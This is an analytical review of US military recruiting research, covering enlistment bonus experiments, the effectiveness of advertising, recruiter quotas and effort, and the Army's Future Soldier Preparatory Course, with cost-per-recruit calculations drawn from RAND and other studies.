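Each new benefit came with about $1.5 million of advertising, and Fernandez could not separate the effect of the advertisements from the effect of the benefit itself. The experiment was also too short to show whether some recruits would otherwise have enlisted in later years. Fernandez thought large shifts in timing unlikely, because recruits enlisted on average less than two months after first meeting a recruiter, but had no practical way to test this.

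A more serious problem is that recruits had to leave the military to use most of the money. If a benefit raised enlistments by 10% but cut the share who reenlisted from 20% to 17%, the number staying for a second term would fall by more than 6% (1.10 × 17 = 18.7, compared with 20). The experiment could not measure this effect because nobody in it had reached the end of a term. The GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *The Cost Effectiveness of an Education Assistance Program (GI Bill)* (1982) that the test was too limited in scope to justify a new law.

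### Bigger bonuses, 1982–84

The Army already paid $5,000 to high-quality recruits who signed up for four years in certain combat occupations, mainly infantry, armour and artillery. From July 1982 to June 1984, it kept this bonus in areas containing 70% of the country's young people. In areas with another 15%, it raised the bonus to $8,000. In areas with the remaining 15%, it offered $8,000 for a four-year enlistment and $4,000 for a three-year enlistment. RAND again assigned the areas at random. It drew up 20 acceptable divisions of the country and chose the best balanced.

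Polich and colleagues compared the change in enlistments from the year before the test across the groups of areas, and estimated the effect on each of the recruit's decisions.

| Effect compared with the $5,000 bonus | $8,000 for four years | $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality enlistments in the whole Army | +4.1% | +5.0% |
| Share of these recruits choosing the bonus occupations | +31.7% | +41.5% |
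| Share of those in bonus occupations choosing four years | +15.3% | +0.4% |
| Share of those in bonus occupations choosing three years | about −29% | +87.4% |
| Total years of service promised to the Army | +6.1% | +8.4% |

Because the effects multiply, the $8,000 bonus raised the number of high-quality recruits in the bonus occupations by 37% (1.041 × 1.317 = 1.371) and the number who signed up there for four years by 58% (1.371 × 1.153 = 1.58). An infantry commander would have seen a large increase in high-quality recruits, but the number across the whole Army rose by only 4%.

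Polich and colleagues projected these effects nationwide. High-quality recruits in the bonus occupations would have risen from about 13,800 a year to 18,900, a gain of 5,100. The Army's total number of high-quality recruits would have risen from 56,200 to about 58,500, a gain of 2,300. At least 2,800 of the 5,100 extra combat recruits would therefore have joined the Army anyway, in other occupations.

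The shifts in occupation and term are also much more certain than the growth in enlistments. The effect on the choice of occupation was about nine times its standard error. The 4.1% increase in enlistments was significant only at the 10% level, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 9%. The 5.0% increase in the areas with two bonuses was just significant at the 5% level.

The 4.1% is the statistical model's prediction if recruiters work as hard as before, not simply the difference between the two sets of areas. Recruiters tend to ease off when their quotas are easier to meet, so the actual gain could be smaller.

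Polich and colleagues did not test whether the larger bonuses drew recruits from the other services. The Army's college money had not done so in the earlier experiment, which is weak evidence that the bonuses didn't either, but a man choosing between the Army and the Marines might respond differently to $8,000 in cash. Some of the 4.1% may therefore have been men who would otherwise have joined another service.

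The experiment may understate what a permanent national bonus would do. The Army could not advertise different bonuses for different areas on national television, and only about a fifth of young men in a 1984 survey knew that it paid enlistment bonuses. The increase was also modest, at about 7% of basic pay and allowances over four years, and the Army offered it in only a few unpopular occupations. The Army refused to cut bonuses anywhere during the test, so the results show the effect of increasing a bonus but not of offering one in the first place.

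### What an extra recruit cost

If everyone who enlists gets a bonus, and the bonus raises enlistments by a proportion *g*, the cost per extra recruit is:

bonus × (1 + *g*) ÷ *g*

With a 4.1% increase, the Army would pay about 25 bonuses for each extra recruit, and 24 of them would go to people who would have enlisted anyway. A 1978 test on 15,000 members of the Army Reserve and National Guard had a similar problem. Grissmer and Hiller (1983), in *Follow-up of Participants in the 1978 Selected Reserve Reenlistment Bonus Test*, report that bonuses of $900 for three more years or $1,800 for six raised the share who signed on again only from 38.4% to 40.6%. If everyone who signed on again had taken the $900, about 18 bonuses, or about $16,600, would have been paid for each extra reservist.

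Restricting a bonus to a few occupations reduces the number of people who receive it but would have enlisted anyway. In an average recruiting area, the $8,000 bonus raised high-quality enlistments from 71 a month to about 74. Polich and colleagues calculated that 15.5 of these recruits would get the additional $3,000, at a cost of $46,500, or about $16,000 for each of the 2.8 extra recruits.

But this leaves out the recruits who moved into the bonus occupations, each of whom got the full $8,000. The national projection, which includes them, puts the Army's annual spending on these bonuses at about $49 million with the $5,000 bonus and $124.6 million with the $8,000 one. The table divides the additional $75 million on the generous assumption that every recruit new to the Army took the bonus.

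| What the recruits would have done with the $5,000 bonus | Recruits | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taken it | 9,850 | $30 million |
| Joined the Army in another occupation or for a shorter term | 3,400 | $27 million |
| Not joined the Army | 2,300 | $18 million |

Each extra recruit therefore cost about $33,000, roughly twice the simpler estimate. Some of the 3,400 gave up smaller bonuses of $1,500 to $3,500 in other occupations. Even if all of them had given up $3,500, the cost per extra recruit would still be about $27,000.

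The larger bonus put 5,700 more people on four-year combat contracts and brought 2,300 more into the Army, so the additional share is about 40%. The other 3,400 are relabelled entrants, who would have enlisted anyway on different contracts. Paying them was still useful because the Army badly wanted combat soldiers and longer terms. The Army gained nothing from the $30 million it paid to people who would have signed the same contract for $5,000. In terms of service time alone, the Army paid about $6,700 for each extra year, which does not account for training costs or recruits who drop out early.

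### Bonuses during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Army later used bonuses on a far larger scale. From 2004 to 2008, the share of its recruits who got one rose from about 40% to 70%, and their average bonus rose from $5,600 to $18,000. *Do Bonuses Affect Enlistment and Reenlistment?* (Asch, Heaton and colleagues, 2010) estimates that without these increases the Army would have had 26,700 (20%) fewer high-quality enlistments over the period.

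The Army did not assign these bonuses at random. Asch and colleagues used past data to estimate how Army enlistments changed with bonuses, adjusting for civilian economic conditions and the make-up of the population. The full study, *Cash incentives and military enlistment, attrition, and reenlistment*, also adjusts for other recruiting resources, according to its summary. The 26,700 figure is the difference between enlistments with the bonuses the Army paid and the number the model predicts if bonuses had not increased.

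The difficulty is that the Army raised bonuses because recruiting was hard. It missed its recruiting goal in 2005. Asch (2019) notes in *Navigating Current and Emerging Army Recruiting Challenges* that earlier studies agree that the wars reduced enlistment but differ on how much. The Navy also increased bonuses sharply in the late 1990s because it was having trouble recruiting, according to CNA, a research organisation that advises it.

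Suppose a war would cut enlistments in a district from 100 to 80, but a larger bonus brings them back up to 90. The larger bonus added 10 recruits, yet a simple comparison would show enlistments falling by 10 when the bonus rose. A model that captured only half of the war's effect would predict 90 enlistments without the larger bonus, so a researcher using it would wrongly conclude that the increase had no effect. If the models missed part of the wars' effect, the true figure could be higher than 26,700.

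The true effect could also be lower than 20%. While the Army was raising bonuses, it also hired more recruiters, spent more on advertising and relaxed its entry standards, and military pay was rising faster than civilian pay. Because these changes happened at about the same time, the estimate for bonuses could include any of their effects that the model missed. There is good reason to think that bonuses on this scale brought in many recruits, but the 20% estimate relies much more on modelling than the experiment's 4.1% does.

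Some of the later bonuses were explicitly meant to change when people joined. The Army paid "quick-ship" bonuses to recruits who left for training within 60 days of enlisting, and paid more if they left within 30. A recruit who leaves in March instead of September because of the bonus fills an urgent vacancy but would have joined anyway. Bonuses also rose by different amounts in different occupations, which Asch and colleagues take as a sign that the Army was steering recruits into particular jobs as well as trying to attract more of them.

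The Army often requires a score of 50 on its qualification test for a bonus. A study of everyone who applied to the active-duty Army between 1990 and 2011 compared applicants on either side of that score. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to enlist, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. But the Army also sometimes accepted applicants with an equivalency certificate instead of a diploma only if they scored at least 50, according to a Cato Institute research brief (2022). The difference therefore can't be attributed to bonuses alone, because it also includes people the Army would have turned away with a lower score.

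Asch and colleagues put the cost of an extra high-quality recruit at $44,900 through bonuses and $57,600 through higher pay. Higher pay is more expensive because it goes to everyone, including soldiers who have already joined. American prices roughly doubled between 1983 and 2008, so the $33,000 from the earlier experiment is about $70,000 in 2008 prices. Bonuses may have become better value once the Army offered them in more occupations, where they could attract people who would never consider the infantry. But the $70,000 and $44,900 figures measure different things, and the lower one comes from the weaker method. In both periods RAND's researchers found that bonuses were not the cheapest way to enlarge the Army, and in the 1980s they thought advertising probably cost less per recruit.

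## Military advertising

An enlistment bonus goes to everyone who qualifies, including people who would have joined anyway. An advertisement costs the same however many of its viewers had already decided to enlist, so it should add recruits more cheaply if it persuades even a modest number of people. It is hard to tell whether it does, because the Army knows who received a bonus but not who joined because of a television commercial. Dertouzos (2009), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Advertising*, puts the four services' spending on recruiting advertising at more than $600 million in 2007, up 150% since 1999.

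### Where the services choose to advertise

Advertising records can mislead for the same reason as bonus records. A service may advertise heavily where enlistment is high, to keep it high, or where it is low, to raise it (Carroll, *DoD Advertising Mix Test*, 1987). Some services have sent extra advertising money to districts where recruiters were struggling, even though the money might have brought in more people elsewhere (Dertouzos and Garber, *Is Military Advertising Effective?*, 2003).

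Comparing districts with and without advertising can give the wrong estimate of its effect if the districts would have recruited different numbers anyway. Suppose advertising adds five recruits a month in any district, and that without it a weak district would sign 40 people a month and a strong district 60. If the Army advertises only in the weak district, that district signs 45 people, 15 fewer than the strong one, and advertising seems to drive away 15 people. If it advertises only in the strong district, that district signs 65, and advertising seems to add 25.

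The services also tended to change advertising and the number of recruiters at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Recruiters may work less hard when a campaign makes their quotas easier to meet, as they may with bonuses.

### Two market tests

The Navy tried to avoid these problems by running an experiment. *The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* (Carroll, Rao and colleagues, 1985) describes research that began in 1978 and included a year in which the Navy deliberately varied its advertising and number of recruiters. Adding recruiters brought in more people, though recruiters' effectiveness depended on how long they had been in the job. Only some kinds of advertising worked, and the Navy reallocated its advertising budget as a result.

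The Defense Department ran a larger test from October 1983 to September 1984 to find out how much to spend on advertising and how to divide the money between the services' own campaigns and a joint campaign for military service in general. In 1981 the Congressional Budget Office had recommended spending more on the joint campaign and less on the others, to save money overall. The services feared that this would hurt their recruiting.

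Researchers planned to test nine combinations of budgets but could afford only four. RAND drew up sets of television markets with similar past enlistment, unemployment and interest in military service, and Carroll's team assigned the sets to budgets at random. The markets assigned to each of the three altered budgets had about 8% of the country's young men, and the control markets had 16%.

| Simulated national budget (services' own campaigns + joint campaign) | Planned spending per man aged 17–21 | Actual spending |
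|---|---|---|
| $68 million + $16 million (control) | $6.99 | $6.80 |
| $68 million + $4 million | $6.04 | $5.37 |
| $15 million + $16 million | $2.89 | $3.96 |
| $15 million + $40 million | $5.25 | $6.77 |

Enlistment fell everywhere as the economy improved, so the effect of advertising has to be judged by comparison with the control markets. The markets with the smallest budget, $31 million, produced as many applicants and enlistments as the control markets, and sometimes more. Carroll concluded that advertising's contribution in the first year after a large change in spending was quite small or virtually non-existent. After reviewing the findings in July 1986, the Deputy Secretary of Defense decided to cut the advertising budget by 25% over fiscal years 1988 to 1991.

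The test was weaker than that decision might suggest. The services could not keep national magazines out of particular towns, so spending in the lowest-budget markets was 42% below the control level instead of the planned 59%. In the markets with the large joint campaign, total spending was almost the same as in the control markets. The researchers also dropped one market that had received far too much advertising and moved another from the lowest-budget group to the control group, which partly undid the random assignment.

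The lowest-budget markets did better than the control markets. It is hard to see why fewer advertisements would attract more recruits, and if advertising had no effect, the two groups should have done equally well. Carroll suggested that the joint campaign was the more productive one and that its larger share of the budget in these markets had helped. This is consistent with the markets where the joint budget fell to $4 million, which attracted fewer high-school seniors and graduates than the control markets. But the markets with $40 million of joint advertising should then have done best, and they did no better than the control markets. Carroll's team ran more than 100 regressions, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

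Recruiters may also have made up for the missing advertisements. The share of young people who reported contact with a recruiter fell by 16.1% in the control markets but by only 7.4% in the lowest-budget markets, even though those markets had fewer recruiters per head. This is consistent with recruiters there working harder to meet their quotas. Carroll's analysis did not account for recruiters' behaviour, and he acknowledged that this omission could make advertising look less effective than it was.

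A year was also too short to show whether less advertising would gradually make military service less attractive. Surveys of young people's attitudes gave conflicting results. The share who mentioned the military unprompted when asked about their plans fell by 44% in the lowest-budget markets and 22% in the control markets. But the share who said, when asked directly, that they were likely to join fell less in the lowest-budget markets (5%) than in the control markets (15%).

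Dertouzos reanalysed the test in 1989 and reached a different conclusion. According to *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources*, a 2004 review of 16 enlistment studies, he found that advertising had positive but modest effects and that the joint and separate campaigns were about equally effective. He used monthly figures from 210 television markets, compared with 72 in Carroll's analysis. The reviewers thought flaws in the design limited what anyone could learn from the data. The test is reasonable evidence that the military could cut advertising by about 40% for a year without obvious damage, but it is poor evidence that advertising does not work.

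### Thresholds and saturation

Studies may disagree partly because the effect of an extra dollar of advertising depends on how much a service already spends. Many advertisers believe that people ignore a message until they have seen it several times, and that after enough repetition, further showings have no effect. If so, a graph of enlistments against advertising spending would be S-shaped, starting nearly flat, then becoming steep, then flattening again.

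Dertouzos and Garber built this pattern into a model of Army recruiting in 66 areas from July 1981 to June 1984. They had unusually detailed records of spending by month, area and medium. For each medium, the model calculates how much of the greatest possible effect a given budget achieves:

share of maximum effect = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − *m* × spending))

Spending is measured in dollars a month per 1,000 young men, and *m*, estimated from the data, determines how quickly the effect grows as spending rises. The share is 0.7% with no spending and reaches 50% when spending equals 5 ÷ *m*. For television, one version of the model gives *m* = 0.0575, so the halfway point is about $87.

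The table applies this formula to an area that signs 70 high-quality recruits a month. In the model, one month's advertising produces extra contracts over about six months.

| Television spending per 1,000 young men | Extra high-quality contracts | Gain from the last $25 |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $50 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| $75 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| $100 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| $125 | 15.1 | 3.7 |
| $150 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
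| $175 | 16.7 | 0.3 |

The fourth $25 brings in more than 15 times as many recruits as the first. In the model, the Army's average spending of $123 produces 15 extra contracts, but a researcher who compared areas spending nothing with areas spending $25, or areas spending $150 with areas spending $175, would wrongly conclude that television advertising was useless.

Magazine advertising reached its maximum effect, about six additional contracts, at about $30 per 1,000 young men. Radio reached its maximum of 13 at about $105. Magazines therefore suit a service with little money, and television is worthwhile only with a large budget. The services broadly followed this pattern, as the Army, which had the largest budget, relied on television, while the Air Force did not pay for television time until the late 1990s.

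Dertouzos and Garber estimated that advertising across all media accounted for 23 to 30 potential high-quality contracts a month in an area that signed 70. This very large effect is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's test. The services had planned to stop national television advertising completely in the test's lowest-budget markets. According to the model, an area that lost the Army's usual television spending would have lost about 15 of its 70 contracts a month, but Carroll found no fall in total applicants or in the Army's share of them. The joint campaign's commercials continued, and the model assumes that recruiters work equally hard whatever the level of advertising, but a loss of one recruit in five should still have been easy to detect.

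RAND's randomised bonus experiment, which took place in the same areas during the last two years of the data, provides another check on the advertising model. In the experiment, larger bonuses raised high-quality enlistments by 4% to 5%. The model's estimates for the same bonuses are −0.6% and 1.3%. Their margins of error are wide enough to be consistent with the experiment, so the model is evidently too imprecise to detect an effect of that size.

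The S-shape is partly an assumption. Dertouzos and Garber chose a formula that produces such a curve whenever advertising has a positive effect, then used the data to estimate where the curve rises and how high. They acknowledge that earlier research on advertising contains good evidence of saturation but little direct evidence of thresholds. *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources* summarises a study of the years up to 1997 that offers some support for a threshold. A 10% increase in advertising was associated with about 1.3% more high-quality enlistments in the Army and 0.8% more in the Navy. The researchers found no relationship in the Air Force or the Marine Corps, whose campaigns were much smaller. Those budgets may have been below the threshold, but the data for those two services were also less reliable.

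Advertising could also bring forward enlistments that would have happened later. Most of television's effect came in the month of the broadcast or the next one, and Dertouzos and Garber suggest that commercials prompted people to sign up when they were already talking to a recruiter. The estimates show no dip in enlistments over the following months, but this does not rule out that some people enlisted a year or two early.

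### What the next recruit costs

Dertouzos and Garber could not repeat this analysis for the 1990s. When they applied the same model to each service's records for 1993 to 1997, the calculations often failed or implied that advertising reduced enlistments. The data had gaps, and most advertising was national, so spending differed little between areas. They got plausible results only by combining all four services and all media. This simpler model explained about 15% of the variation in year-to-year changes in high-quality enlistments, compared with nearly 60% for the 1980s model.

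By 1997 the military's advertising budget bought only about 60% as much as in 1986. According to the simpler model, advertising in the mid-1990s raised enlistments by 1.4%, because most spending was at levels too low to have much effect. Under the same model, doubling the budget would have raised the effect to 8.4%.

The next table compares the cost of gaining one more recruit by different methods, in the prices of the time. The figures for the early 1980s come from the RAND briefing in which Dertouzos reported the 2002–04 results.

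| Period | Advertising | More recruiters | Bonuses or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s, high-quality Army recruits | $6,000 | $5,400 | $16,000 (bonuses) |
| 1993–97, all recruits to the four services | $25,937, or $5,821 with twice the budget | $15,565 | $72,917 (pay) |
| 2002–03, Army recruits | $10,000 | $15,000 | Over $90,000 (bonuses) |

Bonuses and higher pay cost the most in every period. The $16,000 figure for bonuses is probably too low, because the fuller count from the bonus experiment roughly doubles it. The cost ranking of advertising and recruiters is much less certain. Their costs were statistically indistinguishable in the early 1980s, but recruiters were clearly cheaper at mid-1990s budgets.

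The $5,821 figure is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. It applies to monthly spending of about $1,450 per 1,000 young men. The average was $723, with a standard deviation of $286, so few areas can have come close to $1,450 in a month.

Dertouzos compared monthly enlistments at individual Army recruiting stations from 2002 to 2004, adjusting for the number of recruiters, their quotas, the local economy and other factors. He estimated that an Army advertising budget of about $60 million a year brought in nearly 13,000 extra recruits, at an average of about $4,600 each. Using advertising to bring in one more recruit would have cost $10,000, because television was close to saturation. Moving money from television to magazines would have brought in about four times as many extra recruits as a 20% larger budget.

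The best timing also depends on the budget. Dertouzos and Garber calculated that, in the 1990s, the services would have done better to concentrate their advertising in about four months of the year, so that it passed the threshold at least some of the time. With its larger budget in 2002 and 2003, the Army would have done better to spread its advertising evenly, because heavy spending in some months was wasted. An even pattern would have gained about twice as many recruits as a 10% budget increase.

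Dertouzos gives these marginal costs only for the Army. For the other three services together, he estimates almost 14,000 extra recruits a year at an average of less than $8,000 each, but those services' records were too poor for him to compare advertising with recruiters or bonuses.

The cost gap between advertising and bonuses is also uncertain. Asch and colleagues, studying Army bonuses between 2004 and 2008, estimated that an extra high-quality recruit cost $44,900, half of Dertouzos's figure. *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources* also points out that a bonus paid to someone who would have enlisted anyway is a cost to the military but, for the economy as a whole, roughly a transfer from taxpayers to soldiers. Recruiters and commercials, by contrast, use up people's time and other resources. This distinction matters to an economist assessing the policy, although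 a Defense Department trying to stay within its budget has good reason to ignore it.

In 2023, RAND's Ward, Wenger, Cabreros and Schwam added digital advertising to the Recruiting Resource Model, which estimates what different recruiting methods achieve. They found that television was more cost-effective than recruiters, and that recruiters were more cost-effective than bonuses. These results are associations, because nobody varied the budgets at random. If the Army spent more on television when or where it expected a good response, the model could overstate television's effect. The model also cannot show how much advertising contributed to the recovery from the 2022 recruiting shortfall.

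### Recruits from another service

If Army commercials only draw recruits away from the Navy, they add no one to the military as a whole, and the Army's cost figures are too low for the Defense Department overall.

*The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* found that the Navy's efforts increased total enlistments as well as its own. Dertouzos's reanalysis of the 1983–84 test found that one service's advertising helped the others more than it hurt them. An Air Force campaign, for example, also raised enlistments in other services. A young man who becomes interested in military life because of an Air Force advertisement may well go to an Army recruiter. If so, each service gets only part of the benefit of its own advertising and will tend to spend too little, which is an argument for a joint campaign.

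By 2002 to 2004 the services seemed to be taking recruits from one another. Dertouzos estimated that television advertising by the Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps offset about half of the Army's gain from its own. The other services were spending relatively more than in the 1980s. Dertouzos and Garber also suspected that by the mid-1990s, when young people had better civilian opportunities, the services were competing for a roughly fixed pool of recruits.

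Advertising still increased total enlistments in the later study, by nearly 40,000 a year when Dertouzos analysed all four services together. That figure is doubtful because his separate estimates, nearly 13,000 for the Army and almost 14,000 for the other services, add up to only about 27,000, and competition between services should make the combined figure smaller than the sum. Missing data may explain the difference. If services bought more radio or internet advertising in the same places and months as television, and the records left it out, the analysis would count recruits attracted by those media as an effect of television.

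The 1980s findings are more reliable because they come from planned changes in spending, but the recruiting market was different then. The later estimate of competition between the services relies on ordinary variation in spending and on records that are incomplete for every service except the Army. It is strong enough to justify looking at total enlistments when judging a campaign, but not to support assuming that half of any service's gains come from the others.

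### What the services record

Services often judge a campaign by its leads, the people who respond to an advertisement by asking for more information. Leads are easy to count but are a poor guide to enlistment. Dertouzos and Garber found that only 3% to 6% of the Army's leads from 1994 to 1996 eventually signed a contract, and that about 5% of the people who enlisted had been recorded as leads. Most leads came from direct mail. Comparing campaigns by leads favours advertisements that ask for a reply over those that make people more willing to talk to a recruiter a year later.

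The services' spending records were poor too. Dertouzos, in his study of 2002 to 2004, compared the files the services gave him with their official budgets. Only television spending matched well for the four services combined, and the Navy and Marine Corps files fell short even on that. He could not assess internet advertising or sponsored events such as motor races, although these had grown to about 20% and 10% of spending. Central records of the number of recruiters in each place were also unreliable. He could check them only for the Army, where their correlation with the Army's own records was just 0.36.

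Even complete spending records would not show which messages work. The studies in the 2004 review measured advertising by dollars spent or by the number of people who saw an advertisement, so they treated good and bad commercials the same. The reviewers suggested first recording when each campaign ran, so that researchers could test whether some campaigns were more effective than others, and then recording how much time the commercials gave to themes such as training, pay, adventure and patriotism.

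Dertouzos and Garber recommended more controlled experiments like the one in 1983–84. Their results suggest that the budgets tested should differ enough to cover the steep part of the curve, and that each experiment should last long enough for recruiters to adjust. Researchers should also count enlistments in every service and measure how hard recruiters are working, so that extra effort does not hide the effect of a budget cut.

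## Military recruiters, quotas and entry standards

The number of soldiers a bonus or an advertisement adds depends partly on how hard recruiters work. In the early 1980s, a typical Army recruiter had a monthly quota of one high-quality recruit and one other, according to Polich and colleagues. Recruiters could look for high-quality recruits at careers days and science fairs, or wait in the office for walk-ins, who tended to be less qualified.

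Recruiters who exceeded their quota risked getting a higher one later, which helps explain why they tend to ease off when bonuses or advertising make recruiting easier.

### How recruiters can hide the effect of a bonus

Suppose the staff of a recruiting station spend a total of 60 working days a month finding and signing recruits. A high-quality recruit takes three days, and any other recruit takes one. A new bonus, much more powerful than any real one, cuts the time needed for a high-quality recruit to two days.

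| | Days spent on high-quality recruits | Days spent on others | High-quality recruits | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 36 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Bonus, same effort | 36 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Bonus, recruiters ease off | 28 | 24 | 14 | 24 |
| Bonus, recruiters ease off and sign more of the others | 24 | 28 | 12 | 28 |

In each of the last three rows, the bonus would let recruiters sign six more high-quality recruits. A researcher who counted only high-quality contracts would estimate its effect as six, two or zero, depending on the row.

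Polich and colleagues tried to estimate the second row, in which effort stays the same. Nobody records effort, so their model infers it from how many recruits an area signs compared with its quotas:

log H = λ log L + effects of the economy and recruiting resources + log E

log E = γ₁ log(H ÷ quota for H) + γ₂ log(L ÷ quota for L)

Signing 10% fewer recruits who were not classed as high-quality freed enough of recruiters' time to sign an estimated 3.1% more who were. At average numbers of each type, signing one high-quality recruit took as much effort as signing 3.6 others. Recruiters' effort fell by an estimated 2.8% when high-quality enlistments rose by 10% relative to the quota. Polich and colleagues calculated that only 72% of any increase in supply would turn into contracts unless quotas rose too. Without higher quotas, the 4.1% gain they estimated for the $8,000 bonus would have appeared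 as about 3%.

Some recruiters kept enlisting people after meeting their quotas. In 1983, about 30% of recruiters exceeded their own quotas in battalions that were missing theirs, compared with about 40% in battalions that were exceeding theirs by more than 40%. Polich and colleagues therefore assumed that effort falls gradually, rather than stopping, once a recruiter meets the quota. A weakness of the model is that commanders do not set quotas at random. If they set higher quotas where they expect more volunteers, some of the apparent effect of quotas on effort reflects those expectations instead.

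The same difficulty affects estimates for every other recruiting tool. If the Army raises quotas when it launches an advertising campaign, the rise in enlistments includes the effect of recruiters working harder. Changing how recruiters are managed can also have large effects. In fiscal year 2000, the Army began replacing individual quotas with a shared quota for each recruiting station, at different times in different places. Asch reports that shared quotas raised high-quality contracts by about 8% overall, roughly twice the effect of the $8,000 bonus, without offering recruits anything new. But individual quotas worked better where targets were very easy or very hard.

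The job counsellors who help recruits choose an occupation respond to incentives too. In an older study that Asch describes, five extra points towards a counsellor's own awards raised enlistment in a priority occupation by 39%, while a bonus paid to the recruit raised it by 17%. If the Army offers both at once, a study that doesn't account for the points will overestimate the effect of the bonus.

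Incentives can also change when people sign. A recruiter who has met October's quota has good reason to save the next contract for November, while one who is behind may rush to sign someone. Monthly figures can therefore rise and fall with no change in how many people want to enlist. Asch reports that recruits who signed at the end of the recruiting month were 10% more likely to be obese and 40% more likely to need a waiver (an exception to the entry standards) than those who signed earlier.

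A more recent Army policy reported by Task & Purpose judges recruiters over the whole year. In one example, a recruiter who is falling behind has six contracts by June and needs five more, which implies a goal of about 11. An annual goal gives recruiters less reason to move contracts between months, though they may still move them between years. The policy also lets commanders reward good recruiters with time off, which is likely to reduce how many contracts they sign next.

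### What one more recruiter adds

Researchers usually report the percentage change in high-quality enlistments for each 1% change in the number of recruiters. An estimate of 0.55 means that 10% more recruiters bring in 5.5% more high-quality recruits. It also means that an additional recruiter adds only 55% as many as the average recruiter signs. If the average is 12 a year, the Army gains between six and seven from adding one recruiter, even if the new recruiter personally signs 12, because some of those 12 would have joined through a colleague.

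The estimates reviewed in *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources* average 0.55, but they range from 0.09 for the Air Force to 1.65 for the Army, leaving out one negative estimate. Both extremes come from the same 22 months in 1979 to 1981, and the Army study used only half of the recruiting areas in the Air Force study. The reviewers trust studies more when they cover longer periods and compare each area with itself over time. These studies tend to give lower figures, presumably because the services send more recruiters to places where enlistment is already high, which inflates estimates based on comparing different areas.

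Asch's summary of later Army studies gives estimates from 0.41 to 0.63 for various periods between 1989 and 2008, and from 0.15 to 0.60 for 2012 to 2015. The 2012 to 2015 range is wide partly because the effect depends on quotas. If the Army hires more recruiters but keeps the same overall target, each recruiter has a smaller quota and less reason to work hard.

The Army can offer a bonus almost immediately, but it has to select, train and assign new recruiters, who then need more time to become fully productive. A study that covers only the first few months after an increase in recruiters will therefore underestimate its effect. Over a longer period, recruiters look like good value. RAND's *U.S. Military's Increased Use of Bonuses Has Improved Recruitment and Retention* (2010) puts the cost of an extra Army recruit at $33,200 through more recruiters, about $11,000 less than through bonuses.

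However, no single figure holds in all conditions. In *Recruiting Strategies to Support the Army's All-Volunteer Force*, Orvis, Garber and colleagues (2016) modelled the cheapest way to bring in about 63,000 soldiers a year. They compared a force of 5,821 recruiters with one of 6,500, and let the Army adjust its television advertising and bonuses for each. The extra recruiters cost $80 million a year in every case.

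| Recruiting conditions | Unemployment rate | Saving on bonuses | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8% | $1 million | +$46 million |
| Average | 6.5% | $138 million | −$61 million |
| Bad | 5% | $163 million | −$83 million |

Extra recruiters save the Army almost nothing when unemployment is high, because it pays so little in bonuses then, but they replace some very expensive bonuses when unemployment is low. This assumes that the Army has time to plan. If recruiting conditions worsen suddenly and the Army has to rely on bonuses, then in the model, hiring extra recruiters is no longer the better choice in bad conditions, and only looser entry standards reduce the total cost.

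Looser standards also have delayed costs. When recruiting conditions are bad and the Army has time to plan, they save $488 million in the first year but add $412 million later, because more recruits drop out and the Army takes more former soldiers, who earn more. In average conditions, they raise the total cost by $122 million. These figures come from a model that combines earlier estimates, including those from the 1980s bonus experiment, and nobody has tested them directly.

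### The Future Soldier Preparatory Course

A 2022 Defense Department study estimated that only 23% of Americans aged 17 to 25 qualified for military service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026). *The Eleventh Quadrennial Review of Military Compensation* notes that in difficult recruiting years the services have usually met their overall targets by taking more lower-quality recruits.

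In August 2022 the Army opened a course for people who narrowly missed its entry standards. The academic track takes people who score 21 to 30 on the qualification test; the normal minimum for enlisting is 31. The fitness track takes people with too much body fat. Trainees enlist before starting the three-week course. They can repeat it for up to 90 days, after which the Army usually discharges those who still fall short.

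When the course began, the Army had identified only about 2,000 suitable applicants, according to Defense One (2024). In fiscal year 2024 the course had about 22,600 students and supplied about a quarter of the Army's new enlisted recruits, so recruiters had evidently recruited many people who had not already been waiting to join. By January 2025 about 32,000 people had graduated and moved on to initial training. The graduation rate was 92.2% on the academic track and 94.8% on the fitness track.

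Within two years of enlisting, 25% of graduates of the Army course had left the Army, compared with 20% of other recruits. The Navy opened a similar course in 2023, but its graduates left at a different stage.

| Recruits | Army: left during basic training | Navy: left during basic training | Navy: left in the six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparatory course | 11.3% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Academic track | 15.3% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
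| Fitness track | 16.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Both tracks | 18.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

Over basic training and the period after it combined, about 11% of academic graduates, 8% of fitness graduates and 10.5% of other recruits left the Navy. Those who struggled seem to have left after basic training rather than during it, so a study that stopped at the end of basic training would conclude that the course greatly reduced dropping out.

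In the Army, about 78 of every 100 people who start the academic track finish basic training, compared with 89 of every 100 who enter basic training directly. The Army expected to spend $23.9 million a year running the course, or about $1,060 for each student in 2024, not counting military pay. The extra departures probably cost more. Orvis and colleagues estimate that recruiting and training a replacement costs about $65,000, so losing an extra five of every 100 graduates costs about $3,250 per graduate.

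### How many were additional

A high share of the graduates of the Army's pre-boot camp course probably would not have enlisted without it, because the course removed the barrier that kept them out. *Army's Pre-Boot Camp Training Courses Are Here to Stay After Early Success* (Military.com, 2023) described the first 10,260 graduates as soldiers who could not otherwise have enlisted. Someone the Army rejects for a low test score usually cannot join another part of the Army, whereas applicants rejected by Teach For America could still become teachers by another route.

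Some trainees could have enlisted without the course. Until April 2024 the Army also ran a track for people scoring 31 to 49, who already qualified and only wanted to improve their scores. The law also lets each service take up to 4% of its recruits from those scoring 10 to 30 without special permission. A quarter of recruits came through the course in 2024, and this allowance could have covered at most about a sixth of them. Other trainees might have studied or lost weight on their own and enlisted a year later, in which case the course brought their entry forward.

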